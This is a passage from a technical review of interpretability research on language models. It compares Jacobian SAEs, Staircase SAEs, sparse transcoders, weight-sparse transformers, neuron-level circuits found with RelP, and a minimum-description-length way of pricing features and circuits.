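On Pythia-410m, a penalty strength of about 0.5 removed most of the large derivatives found with ordinary SAEs, and replacing activations with the reconstructions damaged the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. On Pythia-70m, the best value was about 1. Stronger penalties made the reconstructions and the predictions worse. Because TopK fixes the number of active latents (L0) at $k$, making connections sparser worsens reconstruction but doesn't change L0. Increasing $k$ improves reconstruction, but doubling it quadruples the number of possible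 edges.

Nearly all the damage was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues did not explain why. One possible reason is that the output encoder can reduce every derivative by shrinking its weights. Training keeps decoder vectors at length one, so the output SAE cannot compensate by lengthening them, and its reconstructions become too short. The input SAE cannot reduce the derivatives this way because they depend on its decoder, whose vectors have a fixed length.

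Shrinking all the derivatives equally would not make the connections sparser. If three derivatives are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, halving them reduces their total from 1.4 to 0.7 but leaves the same pattern of connections. Setting the two small ones to zero reduces the total to 1 and leaves the largest unchanged. Farnik and colleagues compared measures that depend on all the derivatives with measures that depend mostly on the largest. The first kind fell and the second stayed roughly constant, so most of the effect came from increased sparsity rather than uniform shrinking.

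The latents were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs, judging by how well a language model could use descriptions of them to recognise where they were active. The strongest connections were less informative. One linked an input latent that responds to "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t" to an output latent that responds to the same tokens. Both latents have clear meanings, but their connection reveals little about what the MLP has computed. Farnik and colleagues considered interpreting such pairs a subtle problem and left it for later work.

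As a control, they also trained both kinds of SAE on networks with random weights. Derivatives were much sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty increased sparsity more in those networks. This suggests that sparse connections partly reflect something the network has learned. However, the comparison counts derivatives above a fixed threshold. As one critic pointed out, if training made the MLP's outputs smaller, fewer derivatives would pass the threshold even if the computation was no sparser. Stretching the activations in one direction could also change the count without changing the computation. The check on large and small derivatives addresses the first problem for the comparison between Jacobian and ordinary SAEs, but not for the one between trained and random networks.

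### Connections that derivatives miss

A derivative near zero only shows that a small change has little effect. To test larger changes, Farnik and colleagues reduced an active input latent by 1 (the median strength was 2.5). In 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly as much as the derivative predicted. With the other input latents held fixed, 88 per cent of the relationships they examined between single input and output latents were straight lines. Another 10 per cent were zero up to a threshold and straight beyond it, often with a jump at the threshold.

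Part of this success is easy to achieve, because the penalty makes most derivatives very small and a prediction of almost no change will usually be right. The failures matter more for circuits, because a graph based on derivatives would leave out every pair with a derivative near zero but a large change in the output latent. In Pythia-70m, these made up 2.1 per cent of pairs, or about 21 of the 1,024 active pairs on each token. Typically the input latent was just above a threshold, and reducing it switched the output latent off.

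The test also considered only output latents that were already active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examined the inactive ones in five public pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs, with a whole transformer block between the SAEs in each pair. Removing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change on average.

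This is compatible with the 97.7 per cent because the few latents that switch on or off are a tiny share of all pairs, but the activation of each changes a lot, between zero and roughly that of the weakest active latent. Li proposed using derivatives to update the score of every latent, including the inactive ones, and then selecting the top $k$ again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70m, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

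Many of these jumps may come from the SAEs rather than the model. A tiny change in an activation can push a latent past the TopK cutoff, which makes the latents change much more than the activation did. When Li tested a pair of SAEs that used ReLU instead of TopK, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change. The corrected predictions were also a worse guide than the uncorrected ones to how an intervention would affect the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. A derivative can therefore miss a large change in the latents that has little effect on the model's output.

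The penalty makes derivatives small but rarely exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold for which connections to draw in a graph. Farnik and colleagues often used 0.01. Their method also handles only one MLP at a time, and their formula does not cover the gated MLPs that most recent language models use, though they expected it to be easy to extend.

### Few edges on each token, or few edges overall?

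The Jacobian penalty is computed one token at a time, so it can favour the wrong features. In the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, suppose that an MLP simply copies each colour and each shape to a new direction. The output SAE has a separate latent for each of the 20.

If the input SAE also has separate latents, then on a red square the "red" latent raises the output latent for red at a rate of 1, and the "square" latent raises the output latent for square at the same rate, so the derivatives add up to 2. If the input SAE instead has a combined "red square" latent of length one, that latent raises both output latents at a rate of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the combined latents. But over all 100 objects, the separate latents have 20 edges and the combined ones have 200.

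This example ignores how the SAE would use the active latent it saves, and a narrow dictionary may not have enough latents for all the combinations. But it still shows that a sparse Jacobian on every token does not guarantee a small circuit for the layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection to ordinary SAEs can also apply to Jacobian SAEs, even though the training of Jacobian SAEs takes the MLP's computation into account.

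### Comparing different designs

Farnik and colleagues thought that no meaningful numerical comparison between Jacobian SAEs and transcoders was possible yet. A transcoder latent indicates that the MLP performs some computation related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE indicates which input features produce which output feature. They saw these as different kinds of information and thought that comparing them would require new ways to score explanations of MLPs automatically.

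One reader objected that both methods are meant to find interpretable circuits, so researchers could compare the circuits. That seems right, at least for researchers who want to explain a particular behaviour. They could choose replacements that damage the model's predictions equally, then count how many nodes and edges each needs to reproduce the behaviour. The counts would show whether either method made edges simpler by making the graph larger, though not which explanation was easier to understand.

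Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) developed a score of this kind for pairs of SAEs in *SCALAR*. They first estimate how strongly each earlier latent affects each later one by averaging derivatives as the earlier latents grow from zero to their actual strengths. They combine these estimates over many inputs, rank the edges, and keep only the strongest $n$. To compute each later latent, they set every earlier latent without a remaining edge to it to zero and run the part of the model between the SAEs. Finally, they measure the KL divergence between the pruned model's predictions and the original's.

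Repeating this for different values of $n$ gives a curve of damage against the number of edges. The area under the curve is the absolute score, and lower is better. For example, if the divergence falls in a straight line from 2 with no edges to 0 with 100 edges, the area is 100. The relative score divides the area by the number of possible edges. Another pair of SAEs with the same curve but twice as many possible edges would have the same absolute score and half the relative score.

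Most of the tests used a tiny transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Jacobian SAEs scored better than TopK SAEs at the two middle layers, by 24.5 and 9.6 per cent, and worse at the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.5 per cent, but adding up the scores they list for the four layers gives an improvement of only about 1 per cent. They also chose the penalty strength that scored best at each layer, which favours the Jacobian SAEs.

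Their results for different penalty strengths show more clearly what is lost by making connections sparse. The table gives figures for the third MLP, in thousands. The middle column compares the pruned model with the original, so it includes the SAEs' reconstruction errors. The last column compares it with the same model before pruning but with the SAEs in place, so it mainly reflects the damage from removing edges.

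| Penalty strength (thousandths) | Score including reconstruction error | Score for pruning alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 157 | 103 |
| 1.8 | 150 | 104 |
| 3.3 | 142 | 71 |
| 4.7 | 249 | 25 |
| 10 | 403 | 10 |

At a penalty strength of 3.3, the connections became sparser and the overall score improved by 10 per cent. At a strength of 10, pruning did about a tenth as much damage as without the penalty, but the overall score was 2.6 times as bad because the SAEs no longer reconstructed the activations well. The low pruning score is not entirely an improvement either, since SAEs that carry little information leave little for pruning to destroy. In the last MLP, every strength that Fillingham and colleagues tried made both the pruning score and the overall score worse.

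These scores are also a poor measure of circuits small enough for a person to read. Each pair of SAEs had 262,144 possible edges, and the area weights every part of that range equally, so graphs with up to 1,000 edges make up less than 0.4 per cent of it. A design could therefore score well because its performance drops little as edges are cut from 200,000 to 50,000, yet be no better for a circuit of 50 edges.

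### Sharing latents between layers

Fillingham and colleagues also proposed a different design, the Staircase SAE. Much of the residual stream passes through a layer unchanged, but SAEs trained separately before and after the layer may represent the same feature differently. A feature that the model only carries forward can then seem to have many connections.

A Staircase SAE prevents some of this by making later layers share the latents of earlier ones. If the first SAE has 512 latents, the second has the same 512 plus 512 new ones, and each later SAE adds another 512. The layers share encoder and decoder weights, but each has its own biases, which can turn off unneeded latents. About 55 to 75 per cent of the active latents at a layer came from earlier layers. The design adds no penalty on connections, so it also works across attention, where the Jacobian is much harder to handle. Fillingham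 and colleagues estimated that the full Jacobian of one attention layer in GPT-2 small would occupy 2.25 terabytes.

The table compares Staircase SAEs with TopK SAEs. The second column gives the reported change in absolute score, and the third gives the change found by adding up the published scores for individual layers.

| Computation between the SAEs | Absolute score, as reported | Absolute score, from layer totals | Relative score, as reported |
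|---|---|---|---|
| MLP and residual connection, tiny model | 19% lower | 3% lower | 60% lower |
| Whole transformer block, tiny model | 29% higher | 64% higher | 63% lower |
| MLP and residual connection, GPT-2 small | 23% higher | 23% higher | 39% lower |

Fillingham and colleagues prefer the relative score because Staircase SAEs have more latents and therefore more possible edges. The Staircase SAEs had twice as many possible edges across an MLP, and between 2 and 20 times as many across a transformer block. But much of the improvement comes from dividing by this larger number, which lowers the score even when the design needs just as many edges to preserve the model's predictions. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive latents could improve the relative score in the same way. The absolute score is more relevant to someone who wants a small circuit, and it got worse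 on GPT-2, though that test covered only three layers and used three prompts for each.

The Staircase latents were no harder to interpret than TopK latents. In a blind comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from GPT-2, human raters preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

### Connections that are either on or off

Another way to make connections sparse is to remove them for every input. This is possible in principle with transcoders because the weights between their latents are fixed. Dunefsky tried an early version by training a transcoder with a penalty on the fixed weights from its latents to those of an SAE on the MLP's output. The transcoder latents often responded to several unrelated things, and the connections looked strange, so he set the idea aside.

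Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, an early-stage project that followed Jacobian SAEs, learn an on/off switch for every connection. The dictionaries are CLTs for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. If $\tilde{F}_u$ lists the strengths of the latents in an earlier dictionary $u$, and $V_{ud}$ holds the virtual weights from those latents to a later dictionary $d$, the later latents are

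$$\tilde{F}_d = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_u (M_{ud}\odot V_{ud})\,\tilde{F}_u\Bigr)$$

The mask $M_{ud}$ contains a 1 for each permitted connection and a 0 for the rest. Training can't adjust these binary entries gradually, so it stores a number between 0 and 1 for each connection, rounds it when running the model, and calculates gradients as if it had not rounded. A penalty pushes most entries toward 0.

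Each of these connections is either present or absent, so researchers do not have to choose a threshold. During training, the mask can also remove virtual weights between latents that are never active together. Unlike the correction that Ameisen and colleagues used, it can keep connections through which one latent suppresses another. Because the switches are the same for every input, the mask penalty would favour separate latents for colours and shapes in the earlier example, with 20 connections instead of 200.

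Training runs the dictionaries in two ways. In the ordinary run, each dictionary takes the model's real activations as input. In the sparse run, each latent receives only the contributions that the mask permits, and errors from early layers pass to later ones. The loss penalises reconstruction error in both runs, as well as differences between the sparse latents and the ordinary ones. Without this last penalty, the sparse run could learn to reproduce the activations by a different mechanism. The sparse run still uses attention patterns and normalisation scale factors from the original model, so the mask doesn't show how either is computed.

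On Pythia-70m, reconstruction error fell as the median number of connections per latent increased. But even with all the switches on, it stayed above the error of dictionaries trained separately, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. The curve therefore includes both the error from removing connections and the error from running imperfect dictionaries in sequence.

A more basic problem was that many latents never activated on the test text. If fewer than 12.5 per cent of the latents in one of these dictionaries are in use, the working latents are outnumbered by the activation's dimensions. Sparse connections were not the only cause, since many latents also died in comparable dictionaries without masks, though fewer than in the sparse version. The curve may look quite different with better training.

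In a version with about 100 connections per latent, the latents and connections often made sense. One latent responded to capitalised words after "of", although it had 169 incoming connections. Another had no recognisable pattern. In some cases, feature splitting had left the dictionaries without the direction the computation used.

The project's author thought the graphs probably gave little more insight than ordinary latents and their largest virtual weights would have, though he had not made that comparison. He expected an obvious benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per latent, and the results had hardly changed his opinion of the approach. Larger models would also need a more efficient method, because a full mask between two dictionaries of 32,000 latents has about a billion switches, and the number of pairs of dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers.

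### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Some later methods put sparsity in the weights directly. In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two matrices with few non-zero entries:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

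Here $h$ is an activation that enters the matrix. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit, which reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. A smaller $K$ leaves fewer edges but makes the approximation worse.

Yan and colleagues compared their units with transcoder latents in GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They compared only replacements whose effects on the model's loss differed by at most 0.001, a kind of comparison that Farnik and colleagues had thought impossible for Jacobian SAEs. For each task, they ranked the units by their estimated contribution to the right answer, then tested how well the model did with only the top units varying and how badly it did with those units held at their average values.

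The sparse weights typically needed fewer edges than transcoders to reach the same performance, and finding them took less than 1 per cent as much data. Exact factorisations with dense factors lacked this advantage, so it seems to come from the sparse connections. The method also worked when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 and then adjusted the remaining weights to reduce the accumulated error.

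The way edges are counted favours their method, however. Each non-zero weight to a coordinate counts as an edge, and a transcoder latent usually reads from and writes to every coordinate because its training does not penalise this. The edges in the sparse factorisation also end at the network's own coordinates, which may have no clear meaning. And the method gives up low L0, because each unit computes a weighted sum with no threshold, so nearly all the units are active on nearly every token. Describing an activation therefore requires most of the units, even though a circuit for a task can leave most of them out.

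*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains TopK latents at each layer to predict the activation at the next. TopK keeps L0 low by limiting the number of active latents, but it does not limit how many connections each latent has.

Jacobian SAEs leave out attention, where researchers have had more success changing the model itself. Draye, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that models with up to 7 billion parameters can keep their original loss with only about 0.4 per cent of their attention edges. This avoids reconstruction error, but the sparse connections belong to the retrained model rather than the original. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) covers a larger change, in which models are trained from the start with few non-zero weights. Yan and colleagues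 estimate that such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with similar abilities.

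## Are circuits simpler in learned features than in neurons?

SAEs and transcoders take compute to train and leave some of the network's activity unexplained. Many researchers accept these drawbacks because they believe that circuits built from neurons are far larger than circuits built from learned features. An early measurement supported that belief, but a similar experiment on a larger model in 2026 found almost no difference in size.

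### Verbs that agree with their subjects

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how the small language model Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They paired each prompt with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They trained SAEs on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and built circuits from the latents.

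To score a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. Let $m(C)$ be that preference, $m(M)$ the preference of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every node is at its average. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness is the same fraction computed for the model without the circuit, $M \setminus C$. Suppose the preference is 4.5 in the full model and 0.5 with every node set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.7, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the rest of the model gives 0.9, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so lower completeness is better here, unlike for attribution graphs, where higher is better.

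Faithfulness in this sense concerns only the output, so it does not establish mechanistic faithfulness. A circuit could recover the whole preference through steps the full model does not take.

Fewer than 100 latents explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 of what Marks and colleagues called neurons to explain half of it. Removing a few latents destroyed the preference, but getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds.

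Two choices put neurons at a disadvantage in this comparison. The circuits of latents could include SAE errors, each counted as one node despite being a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. More importantly, the "neurons" were single coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. None was an MLP neuron in the usual sense, a number to which the network applies its nonlinear function.

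Latents were also easier to interpret than coordinates. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They inspected the 67 latents in its circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on biographies balanced by gender rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. They abandoned the same approach with coordinates because they could interpret almost none of them.

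### Measuring neurons before the final projection

An MLP's last step multiplies its neuron activations by a matrix to produce the output. If a single neuron determines the verb, a circuit made of neurons needs one node for it. But that neuron usually affects nearly every coordinate of the output, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need thousands of nodes.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They used the same agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than 100 times larger than Pythia-70M, and compared its neurons with publicly available SAEs. They chose each circuit's nodes using 300 pairs of prompts and scored the circuit on 40 other pairs.

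Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than similarly scoring circuits of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons, unlike the output coordinates, form a privileged basis. They also found that a few neurons had much larger estimated effects than the rest, whereas effects were spread more evenly over the output coordinates. A small selection of neurons therefore accounts for more of the total estimated effect than an equally small selection of output coordinates.

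Most of the gap between neurons and SAE latents had now disappeared, but latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits. At this stage, Arora and colleagues were choosing nodes with integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to replace its value with the one it has on the partner prompt, rerun the model and measure how the preference changes. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons for each token, and each would need its own run, so researchers estimate these effects instead.

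The simplest estimate multiplies the change in the neuron's value by the derivative of the preference with respect to that value. This fails on functions like $\text{ReLU}(v-3)$ from the first section. Its derivative at $v=1$ is zero, so the estimate is zero, but raising $v$ from 1 to 5 increases the output by 2.

Integrated gradients averages the derivative over $n$ points between the two values:

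$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}$$

With ten evenly spaced points, the derivative is 1 at five of them and 0 at the others. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives the right answer, 2. But in a large network, derivatives are noisy, and each extra point requires another backward pass to compute them.

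Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant taken from the actual run. Llama's MLPs, for example, use the function

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At $x=-1$ the function's value is −0.27, but its slope is only 0.07, so multiplying the slope by the input gives an attribution of −0.07. RelP holds $\sigma(-1)=0.27$ fixed, so it attributes the full −0.27 to the input.

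RelP also holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, as attribution graphs do. It halves the derivatives where Llama's MLPs multiply two numbers together, because multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives twice the product. For $3 \times 4 = 12$, the sum is $12 + 12 = 24$.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with the measured effects of swapping MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.006 for the simple derivative and 0.956 for RelP.

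When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap between neurons and latents closed. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those on the residual stream. A neuron that is in the circuit at two tokens counts twice toward the 200, and attention, which runs normally during the test, is not counted.

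Results on Gemma 2 were similar, though neuron circuits reportedly matched SAE circuits a little less closely. In the 2-billion-parameter model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They were also substantially smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model, and in both models they were competitive with circuits of SAE latents. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 latents did not noticeably change circuit size in the smaller model.

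### A different ranking, a different verdict

On Llama, latents lost their lead over neurons when the method of ranking nodes changed but the model, prompts, latents and scores stayed the same. The earlier result had therefore depended on the assumption that integrated gradients ranks neurons as well as it ranks latents, an auxiliary hypothesis of the kind Duhem described. As Grünbaum would have demanded, Arora and colleagues produced smaller circuits rather than merely blaming the ranking for the large ones.

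Published circuit sizes are upper limits, for latents as well as for neurons. A set of 200 neurons that passes the test counts however it was found, because the scores come from running the original model. If a search ends with 1,500 neurons, a smaller circuit may still exist. In a test on SAE latents in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found RelP only about as good as integrated gradients, so a ranking method better suited to latents might make latent circuits smaller than neuron circuits again.

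These comparisons also count nodes and ignore edges. When Arora and colleagues looked for edges among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 per cent faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read. They did not measure how many edges a circuit of latents would need. Their result undermines the claim that learned features are necessary for small sets of nodes, but it does not show which basis gives simpler connections.

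### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The resulting graph contained a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same step in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Their method selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions.

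This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate step and that a few neurons can control it. It is weaker evidence that the neurons divide naturally into these groups, because the researchers knew the groups from the earlier study and left out more than 90 per cent of the circuit.

Some neurons also remain hard to label, so a circuit of neurons can be harder to read than one built from latents even when it has as few nodes. The main neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mostly to Houston. In one of the agreement circuits, an important neuron takes positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

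### Does a task have one circuit?

The agreement prompts follow templates, so the same kind of word always appears in the same place. More varied tasks may not have a fixed set of important neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the neurons selected on at least half of the prompts. A circuit is consistent if it contains most of the neurons selected for a typical prompt, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. They repeated the process with attention heads and whole MLPs in place of neurons.

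| Nodes | Ranking method | Median share of a prompt's selection covered | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but largely the same for every task. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks but included very little of what mattered on any one prompt. The two ranking methods also chose mostly different neurons. Only about 16 per cent of the neurons in at least one method's circuit for a task were in both.

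Learned features did not solve this problem. When Li and Subramani used SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, the average share covered was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The two kinds of circuit were about equally specific. In a task where the model must repeat the correct one of two names, removing the 256 latents in the task's circuit did not reduce accuracy, but removing the latents selected for each prompt made the correct name far less likely. The shared latents seemed to represent the template, while those that identified the name varied from prompt to prompt.

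The figures given earlier, 226 latents and 2,242 neurons per circuit, come from the same experiment. Much of this difference, which appears to contradict Arora and colleagues, is due to how Li and Subramani selected the components. They started with 10 per cent of all neurons, or about 24,000. For latents, they took 10 per cent of only those whose activity differed between a prompt and its altered version, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The neuron circuits therefore started out roughly ten times larger, and the experiment does not show that they needed to be.

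### Training networks with few connections

Another way to get simple circuits of neurons is to train a network with few connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI, describes models trained this way on Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps nearly all the weights at first and gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. The design also restricts activations, so that one in four is non-zero where layers read and write.

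A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many coordinates. Gao adds in the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this restriction guarantees sparse interactions without the interference weights that clutter circuits of transcoder latents.

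The OpenAI team tested 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained on/off switches to find the fewest nodes that kept the error below a target while all other nodes were held at their average values. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code about as well.

The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model chooses. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in the entire model, including the 9 the circuit uses.

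A circuit for closing nested lists computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists had this effect in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparser weights also made the residual stream's activations sparser, so the features and the circuit both became simpler. Among models with the same total number of parameters, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both. However, the team could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. This limit and the large amount of extra compute that sparse training takes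 rule out training the most capable models this way.

The circuits also describe the sparse model, while most researchers want to explain an ordinary one. In a first attempt to connect the two, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

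### When pruning creates a circuit

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the training on children's stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On one of the three tasks, however, the difference was small and not every sparse model showed it. Drori also found several signs that the circuits did not describe what the models did.

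In one test, the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, a nonsense task that no model would have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes.

In another task, the model read sentences with two names and had to choose the pronoun that matched the first. During pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of those sentences, so it cannot have relied on that shortcut.

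Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. Normalisation may have helped the pruned models. Removing most nodes makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the last normalisation step magnifies the small contributions that remain. When Drori fixed the scale of normalisation to its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes.

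These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against sparse training. They also show why high circuit faithfulness is not enough, even when the nodes are the network's own neurons. The failure on long lists is stronger evidence for OpenAI's explanation of nested lists, because it occurred in the unpruned model.

A reader of Drori's post suspected, but had not checked, that recent work on circuits of neurons has the same problem. In a large network, someone can choose which nodes to remove so that the effects cancel out. Arora and colleagues had less room to do this because they ranked neurons by estimated effect and did not search for the set with the best score. But they too held nearly all the neurons at their averages and let normalisation adjust. The reader proposed a stricter test that removes random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside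 the circuit. A circuit that describes the real computation should keep working whichever subset is removed.

Later research on sparse models has shifted from studying circuits for single tasks to studying individual weights. A weight can contribute to many circuits and play a different role in each, so *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses language models to look for explanations that hold across all the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have such explanations, far more than in ordinary models.

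## Can one measure price features and circuits together?

The comparisons so far have used separate scores for active latents, nodes, edges and errors. If one explanation of a network has fewer active latents and another has fewer edges, we can't tell from these scores which is simpler, because they don't specify how to weigh a latent against an edge. The minimum description length principle offers a common unit, the bit. Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state, including the bits needed to specify whatever it leaves unexplained.

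### Turning an explanation into bits

Imagine that a sender has to describe a network's activity to a receiver, using a code they agreed on beforehand. The sender transmits the dictionary once, lists the active latents for every token, transmits the circuit's edges, and then corrects any errors. The total length is

$$L = L_{\text{dictionary}} + L_{\text{active}} + L_{\text{edges}} + L_{\text{error}}$$

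Choosing one of $D$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so naming a latent in a dictionary of 1,024 takes 10 bits. When some options are more common than others, the best code uses shorter names for the common ones, and an option with probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

The same rule measures errors in bits. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the explanation gives them 0.5 each. Encoding the model's choices takes 0.72 bits per token with a code based on the model's probabilities and 1 bit with a code based on the explanation's, so the error adds 0.28 bits per token.

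When a measure counts the bits for both features and circuits, choosing bases to make every layer trivial no longer helps, because describing those bases would take about as many bits as describing the weights.

### A price for colours and shapes

In the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, with later layers that read the two separately, the choice was between 20 separate latents (two active, 20 edges) and 100 combined ones (one active, 200 edges). To convert this to bits, assume the following:

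- The sender describes 7,000 objects, and the receiver already knows how many latents, edges and active latents to expect.
- An activation has 20 numbers. Stating a latent's direction takes 8 bits for each, or 160 bits in total.
- Latents are either on or off, so their strengths need no bits. The sender names each active latent by its number, which takes 4.32 bits for one of 20 and 6.64 bits for one of 100.
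- For each edge, the sender names the latent and one of the 20 later features, and uses 8 bits for the strength.
- Both dictionaries reproduce everything to the agreed precision, so errors cost nothing.

| Bits for | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| Active latents | 60,507 | 46,507 |
| Subtotal without edges | 63,707 | 62,507 |
| Edges | 333 | 3,793 |
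| Total | 64,040 | 66,300 |

The combined dictionary is 1,200 bits shorter without the edges, but the separate dictionary is 2,260 bits shorter when they are included. If the later layers instead stored one fact about each combination, the edges would take 3,793 bits with separate latents and 2,129 with combined ones, and the combined dictionary would give the shorter total. The total can therefore differ between two networks that have the same activations, while an SAE's training objective cannot.

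However, counting the edges changes which dictionary gives the shorter description only when the dataset has between 6,400 and about 8,130 objects. The sender states the edges once but lists the active latents for every object, and the combined dictionary saves 2 bits per object. It therefore gives a shorter description for larger datasets and a longer one for smaller datasets, whether or not the edges are counted.

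A different code can also reverse the result. Suppose the sender numbers the combined latents from 00 to 99, so that latent 37 stands for colour 3 and shape 7. A short rule can then connect each latent to the colour and shape given by its digits, so the sender need not list the 200 edges. If an equally short rule covers the 20 edges of the separate dictionary, the edges take the same number of bits in both cases, and the combined dictionary is once again 1,200 bits shorter.

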